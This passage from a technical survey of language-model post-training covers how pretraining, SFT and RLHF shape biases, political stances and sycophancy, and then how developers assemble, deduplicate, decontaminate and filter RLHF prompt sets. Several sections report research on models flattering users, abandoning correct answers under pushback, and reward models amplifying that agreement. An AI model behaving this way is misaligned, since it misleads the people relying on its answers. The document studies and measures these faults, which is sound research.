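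One of their results also counts against the idea that faults simply persist through training. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline. The team suggests that early exposure to the behaviour may have made it easier for later training to target. Whatever the reason, a base model's score on such a test doesn't reliably predict how it will compare with other models after tuning.

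A developer who finds misaligned tendencies in a base model may not need to repeat pretraining. Adding the good-behaviour documents only during a final billion tokens of training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% when the documents were used throughout pretraining. The models trained on these documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks.

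In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared pretraining with SFT more directly. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher number after seeing a high number in the question.

Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared an instruction dataset, which suggests that instruction data was not the main cause. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the groups are. Even 0.104 indicates loose groups, so the instruction data and the random seed also mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture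 as well as pretraining data, but the same pattern appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

### Stances that SFT sets

SFT can have a much larger effect on opinions than it had on those biases. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics throughout training, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and similar models, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points in one Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points instead. In each case the model moved towards the mix of stances in its data, although both datasets are meant to teach instruction following.

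The team then trained the SFT models on two public preference datasets with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. They conclude that this hardly changed the stances, which is a little strong. By their figures, PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points, though its effect was 11 points on immigration and only 5 on abortion. They attribute the small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs expressed similar values and differed in style or length. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn little about which stance to score higher.

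To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supporting answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing answers were preferred. PPO still changed the stance by 2 points or less in either direction.

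Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ did allow larger shifts, as the formula for the optimum predicts. A strong penalty preserves the starting policy's faults along with its good behaviour. The team also cites a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, who found that SFT has a similarly dominant role in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### Flattery before and after RLHF

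Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, has been measured this way the longest. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to repeat a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. This suggested that sycophancy survives training unchanged.

Later tests gave different results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured several kinds of sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter model from the 2022 study over the course of reinforcement learning. The model increasingly tailored its feedback and answers to the user's views, but did not clearly become more or less likely to repeat users' mistakes. In the same year, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

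Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one test the prompt contained a wrong claim, and in the other the user objected after the model had answered correctly.

All the base models shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from somebody described as usually wrong. Tuning mostly preserved this ordering. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, on four datasets, the same kind had the larger effect on a base model and its released tuned version in 196 of 200 cases.

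When the user objected only by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. But the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

This second fault was already there after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, it was worst at the SFT checkpoint and DPO then reduced it, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. An instruction-tuned starting policy can therefore have a fault that its base model mostly lacked, which is a disadvantage to weigh against the benefits of SFT.

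In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) covered many more models (741 checkpoints from 30 training histories) and reached a partly different conclusion. They gave each model a short moral account, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In most of the histories, models yielded to the opposing opinion before any post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of its developers adding instruction data late in pretraining.

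The two results can both be right. A model can probably abandon somebody else's verdict on a moral question more easily than its own correct answer to a factual question. Also, some of the newer base models had been trained on instruction data.

Huang and Cai also asked on which of 240 questions a released model gives in to pressure, and whether an earlier checkpoint predicts them. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's behaviour under pressure adds no predictive information beyond its answers without pressure. For opposing opinions, the base model scored at most 0.15 and the model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 started from that DPO checkpoint, so the high scores mean that it barely changed which questions the models give in on. However, the rewards came largely from automatic checks,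 which rarely bear on flattery. Five Olmo models that skipped SFT and DPO kept more of the base model's pattern, with scores between 0.33 and 0.94 on a broader version of the measure.

### When later training wins

These results support two opposite conclusions. One is that the starting policy matters little as long as later training covers the fault. Post-training almost erased the base model's pattern of weak points, DPO reversed much of a stance once the preference data contrasted stances, and GRPO cut the support agent's rate of flagged answers from 68.6% to 8.6%.

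Training can also make a starting policy worse by adding faults it didn't have. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers agreeing with each mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from an instruction-tuned model. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point.

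Starting from a policy that rarely shows a fault gives some protection against a flawed reward. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a fault that begins at 0.01% and scores 0.1 too high reaches only about 1.5% at the optimum, instead of 89%. But if the fault scores 0.2 too high, it reaches 69%.

A reward model can inherit biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model, the reward model may favour the bias that needs correcting in the policy.

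Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. If those answers all score 0.1 too high, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty keeps sycophancy at the starting policy's rate, so a policy that starts at 5% stays at 5%. The team proved this for the optimum but did not train a model with the penalty, and applying it would require a reliable way to detect agreement.

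### Separating the start from the reward

A developer could separate the starting policy's influence on a fault from the reward model's by adapting the design that Itzhak and colleagues used for SFT. The developer would prepare two starting policies that are as similar as possible except in their rate of the fault, and two or more reward models that score the fault differently. They would then run RLHF on every combination, with the same prompts and several random seeds, and measure the fault throughout training.

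The formula predicts the result if each run uses its own starting policy as the reference policy and reaches the optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the fault rates would be:

| How the reward model scores the fault | Start at 5% | Start at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 lower | 0.035% | 0.003% |
| The same | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 higher | 89% | 43% |

The ratio of odds between the two starting policies is about 10.5 to 1 in every row, while the reward model moves both odds up or down. The values the developer chooses determine which influence looks larger. Researchers would attribute faults to the starting policy if they compared nearly identical reward models, but to the reward if the models were very different.

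One more pair of runs would show why a difference in fault rates persists. Both starting policies would train against the same reward model and the same reference policy, so they would have the same optimum. If their fault rates converge, the earlier difference came from using separate reference policies. If the rates still differ, either training stopped too early or the policies are not sampling the answers they need to learn from, and the next step would be a longer run with more completions per prompt.

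## Where do the prompts come from?

The prompt set determines which of the starting policy's faults training can correct. Before any model scores a prompt, the developer has to collect prompts, get permission to use them, clean them, remove duplicates, set some aside for testing, and decide how many of each kind to keep. OpenAI described these steps for InstructGPT in more detail than is usual for a commercial model.

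### How OpenAI built InstructGPT's prompt set

OpenAI needed instructions to train a model that follows instructions, but customers of the original GPT-3, a base model, rarely sent any. OpenAI therefore paid labelers to write the first prompts, which were of three kinds:

- any task the labeler could think of, as long as the tasks varied
- an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative
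- a task based on a use that somebody had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models

OpenAI trained early versions of InstructGPT on labelers' demonstrations and offered them on its Playground, a web page for trying out models. People who used these versions did write instructions, and their prompts dominated the later stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by users |
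|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The labelers' 11,295 prompts cover fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks, because the team made several prompts from the same instruction, each with different worked examples.

Open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements, made up 45.6% of the users' prompts for the reward model. Another 12.4% were general questions, 11.2% brainstorming, 8.4% chat, 6.6% rewriting and 4.2% summarization. The reinforcement learning prompts had a similar mix. About 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

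OpenAI used no prompts from customers who had built its models into their own products, so the set reflects what people typed into a test page more than the requests that finished products send automatically.

The model could handle about 2,000 tokens at a time, including the prompt and the answer. OpenAI dropped prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and limited answers to 1,000, so that every prompt left enough room for an answer. Most reinforcement learning prompts were far below the limit, and half had 62 tokens or fewer. But summarization prompts averaged 424 tokens, compared with 130 for open-ended writing, so the limit probably removed a larger share of them.

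Reinforcement learning used 256,000 completions in batches of 512, or about eight completions per prompt. A prompt that appears in the set many times with slightly different wording gets many times that amount of training.

### What each source over-represents

Developers now draw prompts from more sources than OpenAI did in 2022. The table lists each source's likely biases, most of them inferred from how people produce or collect the prompts.

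| Source | Likely to have too many | Likely to have too few |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the developer's own model | Tasks the model already does fairly well | Tasks people have given up on or never tried |
| Paid writers | Tidy requests that need no background | Sensitive, personal or badly worded requests |
| People trying to provoke bad answers | Obvious attacks | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
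| Public chat collections | Role-play and automated traffic | Requests from people who want privacy |
| Language models | Clear requests that resemble their examples | Missing context and unusual needs |

Paid writers and users can write prompts about very different subjects. OpenAI's labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, compared with 0.9% of the SFT prompts. Users wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts but only 11% of the SFT prompts, so the paid writers seem to have mostly avoided sensitive subjects. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed the labeling form during the project and did not label every prompt for every property.

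Paid writers are most useful when a developer needs something that users rarely provide. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training a separate version of NVIDIA's model on each of five sets of expert-built tasks from the company Surge AI. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the model's score on the SWE-bench Pro V2 benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. These tasks came with automatic checks or written grading criteria, so they cost more to produce than prompts alone.

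Native speakers can also write prompts that are hard to produce by translation. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), raters found translated prompts unnatural when Apple was preparing to test its models in other languages, so the company had native speakers write hundreds of prompts in each supported language.

Attempts to provoke bad answers, often called red teaming, supply requests that ordinary users seldom make. Anthropic used them in 2022, alongside conversations in which paid workers asked for everyday help. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, as including everyday assistance, requests for information and safety-sensitive cases. Anthropic also showed a language model human examples and had it write more prompts. This was much cheaper than paying people for every prompt, but the model tended to produce variations on what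 people had already tried.

In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on open models from Swiss universities, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of safety prompts can be enough for a narrow purpose. In a final stage, they trained the model to follow a published charter of values. They compared four prompt sources and got the best results from a public set of safety prompts. They kept 8,354 of these, and adding more made no measurable difference. That stage used written feedback from another model instead of a reward model, so the number may not carry over to RLHF.

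Public chat collections contain real requests, but from an unusual group of people. The conversations in WildChat, the collection most widely used in recent open projects, come from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models through a website for AI developers. WildChat's usual public release leaves out 1.54 million conversations classed as toxic, about a third of the original collection, so a developer who relies on that release needs another source of requests that a model should refuse.

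The subject matter also varies between collections. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations in which a user makes a claim. In HH-RLHF, the claims were mostly about facts, while Community Alignment, another preference dataset, had relatively more claims about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. A developer who wants to reduce flattery would probably need both kinds of claims.

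### A comparison of sources for RLHF

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared Arena Human Preference, HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF as public sources of prompts for an RLHF stage that used a learned reward model. The team used only the prompts, not the answers and preference labels that came with them.

HelpSteer3 had more varied tasks, but they were hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks were unsuitable because they were also hard to score reliably.

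Using all of HH-RLHF also made the policy worse, especially at coding and following instructions. The team then removed examples whose old answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which cut the set from 112,052 examples to 75,815. Training does not use the old answers, but a broken one can be a sign that the conversation in the prompt is broken too.

Training on the remaining prompts raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts for which an AI model judges the answers. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. The prompts in HH-RLHF were four years old by then, and the preferred answers in the dataset averaged only 79 tokens, compared with 1,055 in Arena Human Preference. So the newest or most varied prompts are not always the most useful for RLHF, because the reward model also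 has to score the answers accurately. The team described the rejected runs but didn't give their scores, so it isn't clear how large the differences were.

### When models write the prompts

Model-written prompts can outnumber real ones. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think includes 83,054 real prompts from WildChat and 223,123 model-written prompts that are based on descriptions of imaginary people and include precise requirements for the answer. These requirements are useful for training because they are easy to check automatically, but they make the prompts more explicit than many real requests.

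Xu and colleagues tried to make artificial conversations less tidy by having a model plan each one with a hidden trap, such as an early instruction that would matter several turns later. The same model then played the assistant, and a second model checked whether it had forgotten the instruction. The team kept about 30,000 conversations in which the trap was present and the assistant avoided it. They used these for SFT, but the same planning could also produce longer prompts for reinforcement learning.

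Developers can also change existing prompts. Xu and colleagues made prompts for reinforcement learning by adding checkable constraints before or after ordinary instructions. The new prompts keep the subject of the original request but test a different skill.

### Permission and personal data

OpenAI showed Playground customers a recurring notice that it could use their data to train models. Apple does not train its foundation models on users' interactions, so it gives up the most direct evidence of what its users ask for. Its RLHF data instead combines human-written and synthetic material.

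A user who has been given notice may agree to share an email they paste in for a reply, but the person who wrote the email has not agreed. OpenAI filtered personally identifiable information, such as names and contact details, out of its training prompts to keep its models from learning customers' details.

That protection is useful in reinforcement learning even though the policy isn't trained to reproduce the prompt. A good reply to an email often repeats the sender's name or address. If that reply scores well, training makes the policy more likely to produce it, including the private details.

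Cleaning the prompts doesn't remove personal data that the model memorized in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that training on harmless facts can make leaks of such data worse. It tested this with requests for the email addresses of former employees of Enron, whose internal emails became public after the company collapsed.

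Developers also have to check the licences of public datasets. *Olmo 3* removed SFT examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation of the Swiss models, took its prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 but dropped two subsets with restrictive licences, as well as items from sites that forbid crawling.

Reusing public prompts saves work, but it also carries over the choices of the project that assembled them. Xu and colleagues built their preference stage on prompts from Olmo 3's preference data, discarding the old answers and labels, and had 245,898 prompts after filtering. Any kind of request missing from the original set would also be missing from theirs unless they added it from elsewhere.

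### Near-copies and heavy users

Many prompts differ by only a few words. A shop might send the same request for an advertisement thousands of times, changing only the product. If OpenAI added 5,000 of these to its 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts, about 14% of the prompts used to train the policy would be requests for one shop's advertisements.

OpenAI removed duplicate prompts, which it identified by their shared long openings, and accepted at most 200 prompts from any user, or about 0.6% of the set. The average user supplied six. The limit is useful even after duplicates are removed, because a heavy user can send many prompts that have different openings but the same subject and style.

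Filtering out repeated text can greatly shrink a public collection. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about 1.02 million English conversations from a recent version of WildChat, after exact copies were removed. A filter for repeated seven-word sequences reduced these to 247,830. The conversations were used to train simulated users rather than an assistant, but developers who use WildChat for RLHF face the same repetition.

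Some logged conversations come from programs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the collection period, and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the automated traffic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group, which preserves a little variety within each template.

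Matching words doesn't catch requests that ask for the same thing in different words. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which built a test set from WildChat, used a model to turn each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed queries whose lists were too similar. The team read the remaining 368 queries and removed another 46 that were still too similar or not in English.

Sometimes the repeated element is a character. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general chat prompts for Olmo 3, the most frequent characters were Natsuki (1,284 appearances) and Monika (1,243), both from the same video game. The Olmo team limited each character to 10 prompts. A filter for prompts that begin the same way would probably have missed many of these, since fans can write very different stories about the same character.

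Removing copies also removes information about how common a request is. A developer may want more than one prompt about a task that millions of people need help with. It is usually better to remove the copies first and then decide how much weight to give the task, rather than let the weight depend on which users or programs sent the most prompts.

### Keeping test prompts separate

Developers need prompts the policy wasn't trained on to measure whether it has improved in general. Suppose a user sent 20 versions of one request and the developer randomly put a tenth of all prompts in the test set. Almost any version in the test set would have near-copies in the training set, so the policy would look better on new requests than it is.

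*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* split its prompts by user, so nobody in the validation or test set had prompts in the training set. The test therefore measured how well the model served people whose prompts it had not trained on, which is closer to what happens after release.

Splitting prompts by user is harder with WildChat, which identifies users by an encoded version of their internet address. One person can use several addresses, and several people can share one. Splitting by address is still better than splitting at random, but it needs a separate search for near-copies.

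Another problem is that questions from public benchmarks circulate widely and end up in training collections. This matters even when the training prompts have no answers, because reinforcement learning can still train the policy on the test questions by rewarding its own attempts.

For all three stages of post-training, the Olmo 3 team checked the training data for eight-token sequences that also appeared in test questions. They removed a training example if it contained at least half of the sequences in a test question, but ignored matches made up of common phrases or mathematical symbols. Without such exceptions, a filter can delete harmless data. Chang and colleagues found that 11,874 apparent matches with SWE-bench, a software benchmark, came from standard testing code in a single task, and kept them.

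Their search of the SFT data for maths and science questions shows the opposite risk. Matching eight-word sequences found 26 true matches between training examples and test questions. Comparing meanings and then reviewing the results by hand found another 42, so word matching alone would have missed most of the confirmed cases. The team used the same procedure for its reinforcement learning prompts.

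Open-ended prompts need a more careful matching rule, since two requests for a short story aren't necessarily the same question. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed exact matches, and removed partial matches only if they also shared something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

A developer can also train on questions from a benchmark and stop treating it as an independent test. Xu and colleagues did this with LEXam, a collection of law exams. They included 1,600 of its questions in their reinforcement learning data.

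### Setting the proportions

The last step is to decide how many prompts of each kind to keep. The table shows each kind's share of three open reinforcement learning sets, calculated from the published counts.

| Kind of prompt | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 29% | 37% | 29% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 29% | 22% | 23% |
| Code | 22% | 12% | 11% |
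| General chat | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Other, including images and multilingual reasoning | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Total prompts | 104,869 | 171,950 | 349,300 |

Most of these prompts have automatic checks, so the proportions alone are not a guide to RLHF. Olmo 3 used a language model to score general chat, which included some exam questions with reference answers. Apertus 1.5 put its general chat prompts in a separate preference stage, in which the policy answered 242,688 prompts and another model judged the answers.

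Safety prompts are also unevenly spread across stages. They make up about 4% of the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and 6% of its preference data, but the published list of reinforcement learning sources has no safety category.

*Olmo 3* describes a way to choose how much of each dataset to use when testing every combination is impractical. The team trained an intermediate SFT model on one dataset at a time and tracked its test results over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They gave more weight to the datasets that gave better results but kept the four kinds of task roughly equal, with slightly more maths and instruction following. They chose the mix for the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and computing power to repeat the search.

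Some evidence supported mixing several kinds of task, but not any particular percentage of each. When the team trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, higher scores on following those constraints went with lower scores on the general requests in AlpacaEval. Training on the mixed set kept the AlpacaEval score high.

Apple's 2025 report lists the categories of prompts the company used for RLHF. A reward model scored responses to text prompts, including multilingual ones, and to prompts that combined text with images. Automatic checks scored answers to maths problems and to science or engineering problems with images. Apple used English and multilingual datasets in an 80:20 ratio.

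The proportions can also depend on how the developer plans to score the answers. For the first Apertus models, a language model classed 72,698 prompts, about 16% of the total, as ideologically controversial. A language model judged answers to these prompts against a written set of values, and a reward model scored answers to the other 380,537. This avoided applying a general measure of quality to questions where people disagree about what a good answer is.

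Even exact proportions don't show how many completions the policy generates for each prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model generated about a million completions during reinforcement learning, on average fewer than three per prompt in the set, compared with eight for InstructGPT. Methods like GRPO sample several completions for each prompt they use, so the run may not have used every prompt.

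### What developers leave out

Xu and colleagues observe that the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even the strongest downloadable ones usually come without their data and training recipes. According to *K2-Horizon*, open releases disclose the pipelines that produce their data less often than any other part. One exception is *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which NVIDIA released along with datasets for SFT and reinforcement learning and the reward model it used for RLHF.

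Apple's report doesn't give enough detail for another developer to reproduce its prompt set. It lists four kinds of prompt and how Apple scored each, but omits the number of prompts, the share of each kind, and how much of the RLHF data people wrote and how much came from models.

These omissions also make it harder to explain a released model's faults. If the model agrees with users' mistakes, an outside researcher can't tell whether its developer left out prompts containing mistakes or included them and rewarded the wrong answers.

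## Which prompts are worth training on?

Even when a prompt is clean, unique and properly licensed, the policy may learn nothing from it. To filter out such prompts, developers sample completions from a model, score them, and keep the prompts whose scores satisfy some rule. When the scores come from automatic checks, the rule follows fairly directly from the training algorithm, and most developers drop problems that the policy always or never solves. When the scores come from learned reward models, developers agree much less on the rule, and one published rule keeps many of the prompts that another discards.

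### Four prompts, eight completions each

Suppose the policy answers each of four maths problems eight times, and a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Problem | Correct answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
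| B | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

(A small constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero for A and B.)

The policy learns nothing from problems A and B, although they used half of the completions. Problem C pushes four answers up and four down by the same amount, while problem D pushes one answer up strongly and seven down a little. Dividing by the standard deviation gives C and D about the same total weight, since the squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in both cases. But D reinforces only one completion, so if that answer was a lucky guess, the update rewards bad reasoning.

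Eight completions are also too few to be sure which kind of problem this is. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ completions is all right or all wrong with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

A problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time comes out all wrong in about 10% of groups of eight, so B may be a useful problem whose attempts all failed by chance. For easy problems, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that about 43% of groups are all correct and provide no training signal when the policy's success rate is 90%, rising to about 66% when it is 95%. Since $p$ changes during training, a problem that is useful in the first week can be a waste of computation in the second.

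### Filtering once, before training

The simplest filter runs before training starts. For a model that handles images and uses search tools, *Act Wisely* (2026) sampled eight completions per prompt and kept only the prompts that had both successes and failures. This filter would keep C and D and drop A and B.

Some developers also drop problems that are merely easy. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team filtered science and maths problems with pictures. The SFT model answered each question 16 times, and the team discarded questions it never got right and those it got right more than 75% of the time. One reason to drop the first group is that a question the model never solves may have a wrong answer key.

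Sampling 16 answers per question for a pool of a million questions takes 16 million completions, about three times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) needs fewer because it stops early. It keeps questions that the model solves between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so it can stop sampling a question after one success and one failure. This takes about three attempts on average for a question the model solves half the time. Sampling continues to 16 only if all the earlier attempts had the same result.

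For questions that require web searches, even a few attempts are expensive, so the same team instead had a large instruction-tuned model answer each question 32 times from memory and kept the questions it got right less than 30% of the time. This finds questions that need a search, but the policy may be unable to answer some of them even with one.

Another difficulty is that a prompt with graded rewards can have a large spread of scores without a single good answer, so variance alone is an incomplete test. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trains a model to locate things, with a reward between 0 and 1 for how much the predicted region overlaps the right one. If eight predictions overlap by anything from 5% to 40%, and a correct answer needs 50%, the variance is high but the policy learns only to prefer some wrong answers to others. The team discards such examples whatever their variance.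 That may be too strict for RLHF, where a slightly better bad answer can be a useful first step.

A still cheaper filter needs neither rewards nor complete answers. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, let the model write the beginning of one answer and measure how much the question influenced it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid \varnothing,\,y_{<t})}.$$

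Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $K$ is the number of tokens sampled, and $\varnothing$ is the same template with the question removed. A high total means the model would have been unlikely to write this text without the question. Choosing prompts this way took 3.7 to 9.1 times fewer tokens than an earlier method that reads the whole answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.9% on six benchmarks before training and 40.1% after training on the full pool of 1,389 maths problems. Training on the 28 problems with the highest totals also gave 40.1%, while training on 28 random problems gave 39.2%. Across all six settings the team tried, the filter's results ranged from 0.7 points worse than random choice to 1.3 points better.

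This may be partly because this model needs to learn very little from the problems themselves. Liu and colleagues found that a larger model of the same family lost some of its existing ability under the wrong template, and training on even a few problems may be enough to restore that kind of loss. When a filtered set performs as well as the full set, that is little evidence that the filtering helped without a comparison to a random set of the same size.

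### Filtering during training

A filter that runs only once goes out of date as the policy improves. The standard alternative is dynamic sampling, which became popular with DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. At each step, the algorithm samples answers for more prompts than it needs, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and continues until it has a full batch, so every group in the batch gives the policy something to learn from. If 60% of groups are uniform, filling a batch takes two and a half times as many completions, and the uniform share usually rises as the policy gets better.

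Some methods select more narrowly. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the policy solves it at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. This did significantly better than dropping only the uniform groups. ReNCE uses its own training objective instead of GRPO, so the best cutoff for GRPO could differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, so the number of prompts it keeps changes from batch to batch.

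ReNCE also permanently removes a prompt once the policy solves it more than 80% of the time. This saves computation, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that nobody will notice if the policy later gets worse at a removed prompt. Sampling easy prompts less often, or returning to them occasionally, makes such declines visible and takes little extra computation.

Filtering also changes the training objective, which is an average over the prompt set. If a filter keeps prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $w(x)$, training improves the average over $w(x)\,d(x)$ instead of the original distribution $d(x)$. Suppose a developer chooses half chat prompts and half maths problems, and the filter removes 80% of the chat prompts and 20% of the maths problems. The policy then trains on 20% chat and 80% maths. Filtering within each category, or restoring the proportions afterwards, keeps the mix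 at half and half.

### Predicting difficulty without full sampling

Dynamic sampling uses compute to generate answers that it then discards. A third group of methods estimates which prompts will be useful before generating any answers.

The cheapest evidence is a prompt's own history. GRESO skips prompts whose past groups were uniform, and Gholipour and colleagues credit it with up to 3.35 times fewer completions at about the same quality. A more formal version, called MoPPS, comes from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*. It keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, which typically starts out flat. In the simplest version, a prompt with $s$ successes in $k$ attempts has an estimated rate of

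$$\frac{s+1}{k+2}.$$

Problem D, with one success in eight, would get an estimate of 0.2. Before each step, the algorithm draws a plausible success rate from every prompt's distribution and picks the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. Draws vary widely for prompts whose rates are uncertain, so the algorithm still picks those prompts occasionally. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this method trained the model 1.8 times as fast as random selection and matched dynamic sampling with 21% as many completions.

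A prompt's history becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects prompts by their history and then checks them against the current policy. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy, presumably because the policy had learned to solve them since they last appeared.

A small separate model can predict how hard each prompt is for the policy by learning from all the prompts together. If the policy has recently improved at one kind of algebra problem, similar problems that it hasn't seen for a while have probably become easier too. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a predictor, called GPS, and compares it with the alternatives on two reasoning models. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and total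 training time.

| Method | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: hours | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7% | – | 57.1% | – |
| Random choice | 54.9% | 16 | 65.5% | 40 |
| GRESO | 55.2% | 27 | 65.8% | 53 |
| MoPPS | 55.4% | 17 | 65.9% | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 | 67.0% | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 | 67.4% | 49 |

Training on random prompts raised scores by 11.2 and 8.4 points, and choosing prompts well added another 1.6 to 1.9 points. The extra gain is worth having if choosing the prompts adds almost no training time. Dynamic sampling improved scores about as much as GPS but nearly doubled the training time.

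GRESO took much longer than choosing prompts at random here, despite its reputation for speed. It did finish sooner than dynamic sampling, and a method's speed-up depends on the baseline. Gholipour and colleagues found that savings in both time and completions were reported for only 5 of 17 methods for choosing prompts. Halving the completions saves only a quarter of the time if generating them takes half of each training step.

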